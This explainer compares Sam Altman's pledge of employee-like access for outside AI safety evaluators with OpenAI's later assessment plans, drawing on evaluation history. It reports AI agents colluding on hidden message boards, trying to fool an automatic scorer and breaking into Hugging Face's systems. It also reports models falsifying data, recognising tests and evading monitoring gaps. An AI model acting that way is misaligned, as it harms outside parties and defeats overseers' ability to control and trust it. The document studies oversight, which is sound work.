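# Sam Altman's pledge of employee-like access for outside safety researchers, compared with OpenAI's November 2026 assessment pilot

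## How outsiders tested OpenAI's models before the pledge

OpenAI has its own staff to check whether its AI models are dangerous. Since the launch of GPT-4 in 2023, it has also let outside organisations, usually called evaluators, do some of the checking. Before the pledge, evaluators usually had access to a nearly finished model for a short time just before its public release. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" inside the company, and two months later OpenAI announced a pilot with four of them.

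Evaluators test a model by giving it tasks and studying what it does. Some tasks measure ability. METR, a nonprofit research group, estimates how long a task an AI model can complete on its own, and SecureBio tests how well models handle virology problems. Other tasks measure conduct. Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI, puts a model in a staged situation where it could mislead its users or sabotage their work, and counts how often it does. Some outside work is lighter. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions experts who review the company's own test methods, and scientists who try a model on problems from their field and rate how helpful it is.

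Developers make a model through training runs, long computing jobs that adjust the numbers inside it. In a reinforcement learning run, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for the outcomes it produces. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints. Late checkpoints are close to the finished product, but early ones can behave quite differently. OpenAI's recent models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Evaluators want this text raw, meaning unedited and unsummarised, because it may contain the only evidence that a model is underperforming on purpose.

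Companies often use new models internally before releasing them. Many of these models work as agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, running code and using other software. Some models are never released. An internal-only model is one that the company uses or tests but has not released.

### Tests just before release

The terms that OpenAI set out in November 2025 fairly represent normal practice. By default, evaluators got models that were ready for release or that OpenAI meant to release. They could get more access where a safety question required it. For GPT-5, the groups testing for cyber and biological risks received versions with and without safeguards, and several others could read the chain of thought directly. OpenAI offered every evaluator payment or free use of its models, which some declined, and payment never depended on the result.

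Evaluators signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published, checking it for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released define confidential information to include the output of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the contract. Read literally, this definition meant that an evaluator who thought the testing conditions were poor needed OpenAI's permission to describe them.

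Apollo Research worked under arrangements like these for two years. Its *A Science of Scheming* lists assessments of thirteen OpenAI releases between August 2024 and September 2026, and the more recent entries mostly concern a "near-final" checkpoint. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo could also compare the model with earlier checkpoints.

The last model covered before Altman's pledge is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Apollo had access to a near-final version for three days, and to its chain of thought on two of them. It tested Astra in six environments. In one, a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra could falsify data labels. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100.

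Apollo concluded that the low rates, despite the enormous apparent improvement, were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. The assessment window was short, and Astra's reasoning often contained remarks that it was being tested. At one high setting of reasoning effort, such remarks appeared in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5, and at the maximum setting they appeared in 50.6%. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in actual use. Apollo could not say whether the problem had grown since GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had never had access to that model's chain of thought.

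Like Apollo, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran out of time. It examined how easily a monitor could follow Astra's reasoning, but it did not finish its tests of Astra working as an agent, and it listed limited testing time among the limits on its analysis. Apollo and the institute were among the most experienced evaluators anywhere, and OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

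### METR's view inside four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as companies, without tying the work to any product launch. It wanted to know whether the companies' internal AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents operating without human knowledge or permission. It published the results on 19 May.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them hard to shut down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits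 the depth of access with letting the group bound the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR considers periodic reviews of a whole company much more promising for this kind of risk than the usual study of a single model at release.

METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which of its non-public facts could be published, and METR then wrote the public version. No company had the right to approve that version, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier deals. But companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Companies could also withdraw at any point before approving disclosures, without the public learning that they had taken part.

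METR said that its dependence on good relations with the companies had shaped both the exit option and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It still stood by its conclusions, but asked for clearer disclosure standards in future assessments.

Another project in the report came closer to what Altman later promised. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, with access to internal systems, to test the software Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. An Anthropic employee had initiated this project separately from the four-company exercise.

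### The Hugging Face incident

METR expected rogue deployments to become harder to stop in the months after its report. On 12 May, before METR published the report, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs left a note for other agents, even though it was supposed to work alone.

In July, it became public that AI agents had escaped from an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability. The test environment was meant to keep them off the internet and mostly apart from one another. The agents set up an improvised message board, shared what they found, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI at first said the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. The later outside investigation found that they were mostly trying to learn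 how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its systems. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agent it was. OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's security staff to the agents, and they connected them to the breach on 20 July. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said publicly that its models were responsible. It later called the episode a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

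Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so no pre-release test would have covered it. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for a smaller part. OpenAI had released Sol on 9 July, in the middle of these events, and Apollo's assessment for that launch had found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. That finding is consistent with Sol's part in the activity, because it was a narrow comparison and Sol ran with reduced safeguards in the July test. Still, an outsider relying on published assessments would not have known what was happening in OpenAI's research systems that week.

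### Six days on the premises

OpenAI brought in three outside groups. CrowdStrike, a security firm, helped OpenAI check its understanding of what the agents had done on its own network and elsewhere. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety research groups, examined why the agents behaved as they did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. It invited the team back twice in August, once to clear up questions about the data and run more experiments, and once to supply a fuller set of transcripts after the team complained of gaps.

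The access was deep by earlier standards. The three received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, about 1,300 transcripts with raw chain of thought, and time with OpenAI staff. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, reports that OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the transcripts the team reviewed were from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans for fixing the problem. The investigators were also not asked to check OpenAI's own account of the incident, published the same day, and did not see it beforehand.

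OpenAI had agreed at the outset that the team could describe the broad scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private report to OpenAI contained over a hundred excerpts of raw chain of thought. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public report, citing intellectual property, and the authors paraphrased some of the rest. METR found that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. It thanked the company for being "very forthcoming" and called the exercise an excellent precedent. That praise should be given slightly less weight because METR also wrote that, while drafting, it was conscious of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again.

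### Pressure from Congress

Several members of Congress were less impressed, including Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who had written to Altman on 10 August asking for the logs. Altman's company replied on 31 August. On 2 September Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and said that "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access were no substitute for public release. He was most troubled by the limited dates, which excluded both the agents' message boards in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. He gave the company until 15 September to answer in full.

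A week later, Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, sent a letter. Citing *The New York Times*, Blumenthal (2026) wrote that OpenAI had "dictated the terms of the audit", allowing data on only one week and limiting other access. He asked whether OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood anything they requested, and whether the two groups had seen complete logs for the whole episode. He also asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that oversees safety, had learned of the breaches and what part it had played in the work with the outside investigators.

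METR's own account supports much of the complaint. The formal window was about two and a half weeks, but the transcripts came almost entirely from one week, and OpenAI chose the boundaries. The account gives less support to the idea that the company stonewalled the investigators within those boundaries, given the two return visits and the extra data. METR could not trace the agents' activity outside the dates it had been given. As an example of such activity, Blumenthal cited nearly 20,000 posts that other researchers had since found on an abandoned German website, apparently written by OpenAI agents.

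Blumenthal also tied the matter to Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. The METR and Redwood team had relied heavily on that kind of text. Blumenthal asked for answers by 24 September and argued that the episode showed the need for mandatory independent audits, which one of his bills would require. No public reply from OpenAI to his letter has come to light, though the company may have replied privately.

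Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, also wrote to Altman on 9 September. He accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details" and called it "reckless" to have continued testing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. Solender and Curi (2026) broke the news of his investigation the next morning in *Scoop*, and Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026) reported that he had sent 16 questions, due on 1 October. By 11 September, ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) presented the scrutiny as bipartisan. Altman made his pledge the next day, before any of the three deadlines.

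## What Altman promised in September 2026

Altman made his pledge on 12 September 2026 in a four-sentence post on X, replying to an essay published that day by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), a blog post, quoted the reply within hours. Altman agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier", meaning that companies should control how fast the most advanced AI improves, and wrote that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. He called a commitment to "independent evaluators with employee-like access" a "great idea" and added that "we will do the same". He wrote that OpenAI would have more to share soon.

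Nothing else in the post concerns evaluators. Altman did not say who they would be, what they could see, whether they could publish or when they would start. Most of the pledge's content therefore depends on what "the same" refers to, which readers have to work out from what Amodei said.

### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies should slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He now favored slowing down because AI was helping to build its successors, which had made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer, and because of the Hugging Face incident. He feared that in six to twelve months, a group of agents with aims similar to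 those in the incident but more ability could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and did not treat this one as OpenAI's failure alone.

His plan has three steps. Companies would first admit outside evaluators. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support for this, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei called on governments to require other companies to match it.

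Under that first step, each leading AI company would give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators embedded in the company. Amodei named METR as an example. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether models act as their developers intend. They would look at the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

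Amodei also explained why the documents that companies already publish are insufficient. Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he wrote. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, identified this as the essay's most important admission. It also helps to clarify what "employee-like" means. If a company gives evaluators records it has selected, it is still choosing what to include and omit, even if they read the records in its offices. METR and Redwood's investigation in the summer had this weakness, because OpenAI decided which dates they could examine.

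Anthropic's own version of the first step was more concrete. It would give evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings, according to Constantin's (2026) report for the technology site The Next Web, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

### Who promised desks and badges

Some later coverage credits these details to Altman. Constantin's report of 12 September listed the desks, badges and laptops under Anthropic's plans, and had Altman promising only to match the commitment to employee-like access. Ten days later, Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that Altman had promised desks, badges and laptops, with the right to publish. The article links to the 12 September report as support, but that report does not support the claim. Altman's post mentions none of these things.

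The mistake makes OpenAI's next announcement look like a retreat from specific terms, but Altman had spelled out none when he made the pledge.

### How much "the same" covers

Altman's pledge can be read so strictly that it promises almost nothing, but that is a poor reading of a public reply to a rival who had just made a commitment of his own. On the strict reading, "the same" refers only to Altman's own sentence, and OpenAI has to give independent evaluators only some form of access that it is willing to call employee-like. The grammar even allows a reading in which the "great idea" was *committing* to such evaluators, so that Altman announced only that OpenAI would make a commitment later.

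On the broadest reading, Altman committed OpenAI to everything in Anthropic's version, including the laptops. That reading relies heavily on one sentence, which Altman wrote the day the essay came out. He had been discussing pacing with colleagues for weeks, but did not say they had discussed evaluators, and he may not have considered the practical details at all.

Amodei's general description of the first step is a better guide than either. He wrote it for every leading AI company, including OpenAI, and it contains the phrase that Altman repeated. Since Altman answered "we will do the same", it is fair to hold him to the main terms of the proposal. OpenAI would then have to give a team working inside the company continuing access, including to how it trains its models. Desks and badges are Anthropic's way of providing this access, and OpenAI could choose another as long as evaluators could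 see about as much.

It is less clear whether the pledge lets outside researchers publish what they find. Neither the phrase "employee-like" nor the comparison with banking suggests that it does, because employees of AI companies generally have to keep what they learn confidential, and bank supervisors report to a regulator and mostly keep their findings from the public. But METR and Apollo have no regulator to report to. If they cannot publish, they can tell only the company what they have found, and Amodei wanted evaluators so that others could verify a company's promises. Altman's own reasoning also supports publication. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), he accepted that the shift towards safety would have a downside, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.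 Private reports to OpenAI would do little for anyone else's confidence. It is therefore fair to read the pledge as implying some freedom to publish, though how much is an open question.

Another difficulty with borrowing terms from a competitor is that the competitor may change them. In October, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). If Anthropic gave its evaluators less than Amodei had described, OpenAI could give equally little and still say it had done "the same". It makes more sense to judge Altman by the proposal he was answering on 12 September, whatever either company did later.

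The table breaks the pledge into terms that an outsider could check. "Stated" terms appear in Altman's post, and "implied" terms follow from the proposal he adopted or from the ordinary meaning of his words.

| Term | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Altman: "independent evaluators" | Stated, but without names, numbers or a test of independence |
| What information they see | Altman: "employee-like access"; Amodei: training as well as finished models | Level of access stated but undefined; coverage of training implied |
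| Which people they can talk to | Employees can ordinarily put questions to colleagues | Implied; any limits left open |
| Where they work | Amodei: a team embedded in the company | Implied |
| Freedom to publish | Anthropic's version: a right to publish findings | Implied; delays and redactions left open |
| Duration | Amodei: "ongoing" access | Implied; no minimum period |
| Start date | Altman: more to share soon | Left open |

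Even the stated terms leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. An employee who trains models can see very different things from one who sells subscriptions, and Altman did not say which he meant. The plural "evaluators" could mean several organisations or several people from one organisation.

The meaning of "independent" was also open to dispute. Within days, Anthropic announced that it would embed evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm it is paying at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funds should pay for such work, but these did not yet exist. Constantin contrasted this arrangement with the European system for checking products against legal requirements, in which the assessors have no commercial stake in the result. Anthropic's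 practice thus suggests that an evaluator could be "independent" while taking large sums from the company it examines, and Altman's post does not rule out such an arrangement at OpenAI.

### What OpenAI added on 22 September

In the week after his post, Altman argued for pacing AI development rather than stopping it, under federal rules built on "safety cases", which are structured arguments that an activity's risks are under control. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reported that he also backed independent auditors and shared standards, apparently in the same statement. Auditing differs slightly from the employee-like access he had promised in the post, because an auditor usually checks what a company has claimed about itself, while someone with an employee's access can also find problems about which the company has made no claim.

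OpenAI gave its first details on Tuesday, 22 September. Bloomberg reported that the company would let outside groups carry out technical safety assessments while it was training and evaluating a model, rather than only before launch. OpenAI was in talks with groups including METR and Redwood Research. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts, said it was talking both to organisations it had used before and to new ones. But OpenAI did not name a partner, set a date or give terms of access.

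Assessment during training would give outsiders earlier access than Apollo had received. Apollo had three days with a nearly finished GPT-6 Astra, after OpenAI had made most of the decisions that shaped the model. Outsiders who see a model earlier can ask whether its training is rewarding the wrong behaviour while OpenAI can still change that training. This also brought OpenAI closer to Amodei's proposal, which covered training from the beginning.

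OpenAI offered less office access than Amodei had proposed, which was for a team to work inside the company all the time. OpenAI said it might bring evaluators into its offices for the most sensitive work, and noted that it had done so before. Under its plan, the company would grant this access as an exception for particular projects, much as it had in the summer.

Later that day OpenAI published a longer document by Ahmad, which sets out four areas for outside assessment and seven principles for how the work should run. Ahmad wrote that access should let assessors question OpenAI's assumptions, find dangers it has overlooked and judge for themselves how well its safeguards work. *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the document's contents.

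Much of the document depends on two definitions. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that is relevant to its safety and testable with evidence. OpenAI should say which risks and conditions the claim covers, what it assumes and when it no longer applies. A safety case combines such claims into one argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and it has to include the uncertainties and any remaining risk.

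OpenAI wants outsiders to assess these safety cases at every stage, from training and evaluation to internal use and public release. It expects several assessors to divide the work by expertise. They would ask whether the evidence supports the argument and whether OpenAI's staff kept to the conditions in it. They would also ask whether training methods reward deception, getting around restrictions, or "reward hacking", in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. This last question is directly relevant to the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer.

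Assessors would also test the safeguards around a model, using "grey box" access, which means partial knowledge of how a system works inside. They would check whether the safeguards withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions, and whether they prevent the model from giving people significant new abilities in hacking or biology. OpenAI also wants authorised tests under realistic conditions to see how agents deal with access controls and the isolated environments meant to contain them.

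An assessor who completed the whole programme would know far more about OpenAI than the evaluators of GPT-6 Astra did. But the programme ties access to each job. Someone with grey box access to test a safeguard does not necessarily see the training records, and someone checking one safety case may have no reason to look at another. Amodei also wanted evaluators to report incidents, which requires them to see things that nobody had planned to show them. Ahmad wanted assessors to find risks OpenAI had missed, which suggests a similar freedom, but whether they got it would depend on terms that OpenAI had not yet set.

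The document is more definite about publication. Companies would have time to fix the problems assessors found before the findings were published, and could request redactions. Both provisions imply that assessors will normally publish, which makes it harder to argue that the pledge never included publication. They also improve on OpenAI's standard contracts, which required evaluators to get the company's approval before publishing.

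Delaying publication to allow time for repairs makes sense when a finding would help an attacker, and security researchers often give software companies such a period. The case for delay is weaker when the finding is about conduct, for example that OpenAI's staff ignored a condition in a safety case. Publishing that would not usually help an attacker, and a delay would mainly let the company announce the problem and the solution together. The right to *request* a redaction also does not settle who decides when the assessor disagrees.

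### The White House Accord

A week later, on 29 September, OpenAI made a separate commitment when its president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement between President Donald Trump and six companies. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI also signed. "Super intelligence" was Trump's new name for artificial intelligence, so the title does not limit the agreement to a future kind of system.

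The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
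2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it identifies.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement. It receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Altman's pledge has no legal force either, so if OpenAI breaks either commitment, an outsider can do little more than point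 that out.

The accord's terms on outside assessment are much less demanding than the pledge's. A single auditor would satisfy them, with the narrower job of determining whether the company's controls work. None of the four layers requires employee-like access, continuous presence or publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likewise describes the accord's commitment as being to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". It lists this separately from Anthropic's own earlier promise, under which the company had by then begun giving a METR team employee-like access.

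Suppose OpenAI hired an accounting firm to review its monitoring systems once a year and report privately to a board committee. This could satisfy the third layer of the accord, but it would fall far short of what Amodei proposed and Altman endorsed.

The accord is stronger than Altman's post in one respect. It has the outside assessor report to a body above the company's management, and makes that body responsible for ensuring that the company fixes the faults. At OpenAI the obvious candidate is the Safety and Security Committee. Three weeks earlier, Blumenthal had asked about the committee's part in the Hugging Face investigation. Altman's post includes no such arrangement, so an evaluator could have all the access he promised without anyone being obliged to act on the findings.

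When OpenAI announced its pilot in November, it presented the work as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, as Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found it plausible that the pilot met the accord but thought that it did not meet the pledge, and took the omission as a sign that OpenAI was backing away from the pledge. The omission is weak evidence of that, since a company might naturally cite a formal agreement signed at the White House over a short post on X. But meeting the accord does not fulfill the pledge, which Altman made seventeen days before the accord existed and in response to a more demanding proposal.

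## What employee-like access would have to include

Altman did not say which kind of employee he meant, so readers have to look elsewhere for a standard to judge the pledge by. There are four reasonable candidates: the access OpenAI's own safety researchers have, an open letter from the week after the pledge, a published standard called AEF-1, and Anthropic's October agreement with METR. The four are mostly consistent on what evaluators should be able to see, but less so on who counts as independent.

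### The access of OpenAI's own safety researchers

The most literal standard is what an OpenAI employee doing similar work can see and do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), written mainly at the research group GovAI, uses a version of this standard. It defines embedded evaluators' access as comparable to that of employees who carry out similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers.

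Such an employee works with internal models, training environments and the software that monitors the company's agents. The paper also lists agent logs, incident reports, meetings and internal messaging channels as useful access. An employee who sees an odd entry in a log can ask the colleague who wrote the software and then look at more logs, without negotiating a new agreement. METR and Redwood had much less freedom when they investigated the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

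This standard stays close to Altman's words and would stay current, because evaluators would get new tools when OpenAI's researchers did. Outsiders would find it hard to check, though, since only OpenAI knows exactly what its researchers can access. It is also a poor guide to anything besides access, because managers choose what employees work on, can dismiss them, and expect confidentiality.

### The open letter of 18 September

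Six days after the pledge, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is a network of outside evaluators, which the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. Their number later passed 200, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The letter begins by welcoming several companies' support for embedding evaluators, with a link to Altman's post, and then sets five conditions:

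1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them, have other significant commercial business with them, or make payment depend on what they find.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them share where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact only through a time-limited process, to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
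4. Companies do not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
5. Evaluators get the access of the company's "highly privileged employees", including the systems, data, tools and physical spaces open to senior staff who do comparable risk assessments. They can also talk candidly and one-on-one with relevant staff. The main exception is data belonging to customers and other third parties.

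The letter covers much of what the comparison with an employee leaves out, particularly publication and retaliation. But Altman never agreed to it, which weakens it as a test of his pledge. Some of its terms are vague, such as "significant" commercial business, and some signatories have an interest in the outcome. Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff signed in a personal capacity, and both organisations later joined OpenAI's pilot.

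Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the Forum's twelve members meet their own first condition. He describes shared funders, overlapping boards and people who move between AI companies and the organisations that evaluate them. The chief executive of Guidelight, for example, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. These ties are a good reason to examine each evaluator closely, but they do not count against the condition itself, which Bak-Coleman wants companies and evaluators to take more seriously.

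### AEF-1

On 4 December 2025, nine months before the pledge, the Forum published a standard called *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It includes a checklist for evaluators, which METR completed for its *Frontier Risk Report*. The letter also lists Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters.

AEF-1 is therefore the only one of the four candidates that several organisations had put into practice as a standard before Altman's post. Its independence clauses prohibit the company under evaluation from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and require the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest.

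The checklist's employment question is weaker than it sounds. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman points out that it asks only whether staff *simultaneously* work for the company or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment of that company, and the checklist still recorded "No". METR disclosed the talks on its own disclosures page, which is Bak-Coleman's source, but the checklist did not require it to. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

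AEF-1 also does not expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the competitor held. This matters when AI companies invest in the organisations that assess their rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

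AEF-1 is best used as a minimum standard for judging the pledge. The Forum wrote it for third-party evaluations in general, when nearly all evaluators worked from outside the company. An evaluator could meet AEF-1's independence clauses while testing a model remotely for three days, which would not be employee-like access.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff employee-like access. They have almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese article on the agreement (Akinai, 2026). Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work. METR will publish its risk assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto, though it can require narrow redactions of sensitive material.

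Anthropic explained that it wants public accountability but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as how much computing power the company uses. Evaluators can see this material and publish their evidence and conclusions. The aim is to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

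The agreement is a valuable standard because Anthropic, which competes directly with OpenAI and has similar secrets to protect, agreed to it. OpenAI therefore cannot easily argue that such terms are impractical. But Anthropic made the agreement a month after the pledge, so it is better evidence of what is feasible than of what Altman meant.

Anthropic's other evaluators, who include SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI could likewise give some evaluators narrow tasks without breaking its pledge, provided that at least one team had close to an employee's access. Accenture's large contract with Anthropic appears to fail the open letter's condition about other commercial business.

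In September, before the terms were public, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too weak because it had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic socially, and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The right to publish partly addresses this criticism, because a company that ended the arrangement after a critical report would attract attention, but it does not give METR the powers of a bank regulator. Access is also of little use without competent work. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

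### Why Apollo wants evaluators inside the company

These documents describe what evaluators should get. Apollo made the clearest case for giving them that much in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026). It argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Apollo argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. A misaligned model might start a rogue deployment or tamper with the training of its successor. To investigate these risks, evaluators need access to internal-only models, checkpoints from different stages of training, and records of what agents have done.

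Early checkpoints matter because training can both create problems and hide them from evaluators who see only the final checkpoint. Charnock and colleagues cite research on a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, during which the share of samples where the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. They also warn that a model's scheming may increase during training and then disappear from view because the model learns to describe its plans innocuously.

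Apollo also says that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. A model that sometimes misbehaves is more dangerous if the company's monitors miss some of its work, or if nobody acts on their alerts. METR found such gaps during a three-week project inside Anthropic in March 2026. Changing a single software setting could make an agent's activity look as if it came from somewhere else, which made monitoring much less likely. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A separate bug left the work of some subagents, which are agents launched by other agents, unmonitored.

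Testing the model alone would not have revealed either flaw. An evaluator has to examine the monitoring software, read incident records and ask staff how they handle alerts.

Apollo's remaining concern is that models may notice they are in a test, as GPT-6 Astra often did. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the evaluation institute AVERI, describes an experiment in which o3 covertly misbehaved less when its reasoning mentioned a possible test. When researchers removed such mentions, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted them in another set of runs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

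Researchers can do this experiment only if they can edit the model's reasoning, which customers cannot do. Seeing the raw chain of thought is also not enough, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Claude Mythos Preview model and found signs that it recognised a test without writing so in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% in which it mentioned the test. Evaluators therefore need some access to activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it produces an answer. Apollo and AVERI also want evaluators to be able to fine-tune models (train them a little further) and test versions with fewer safeguards. As a general rule, they want outsiders to get the kinds of access the company's own evaluators used, or an equivalent.

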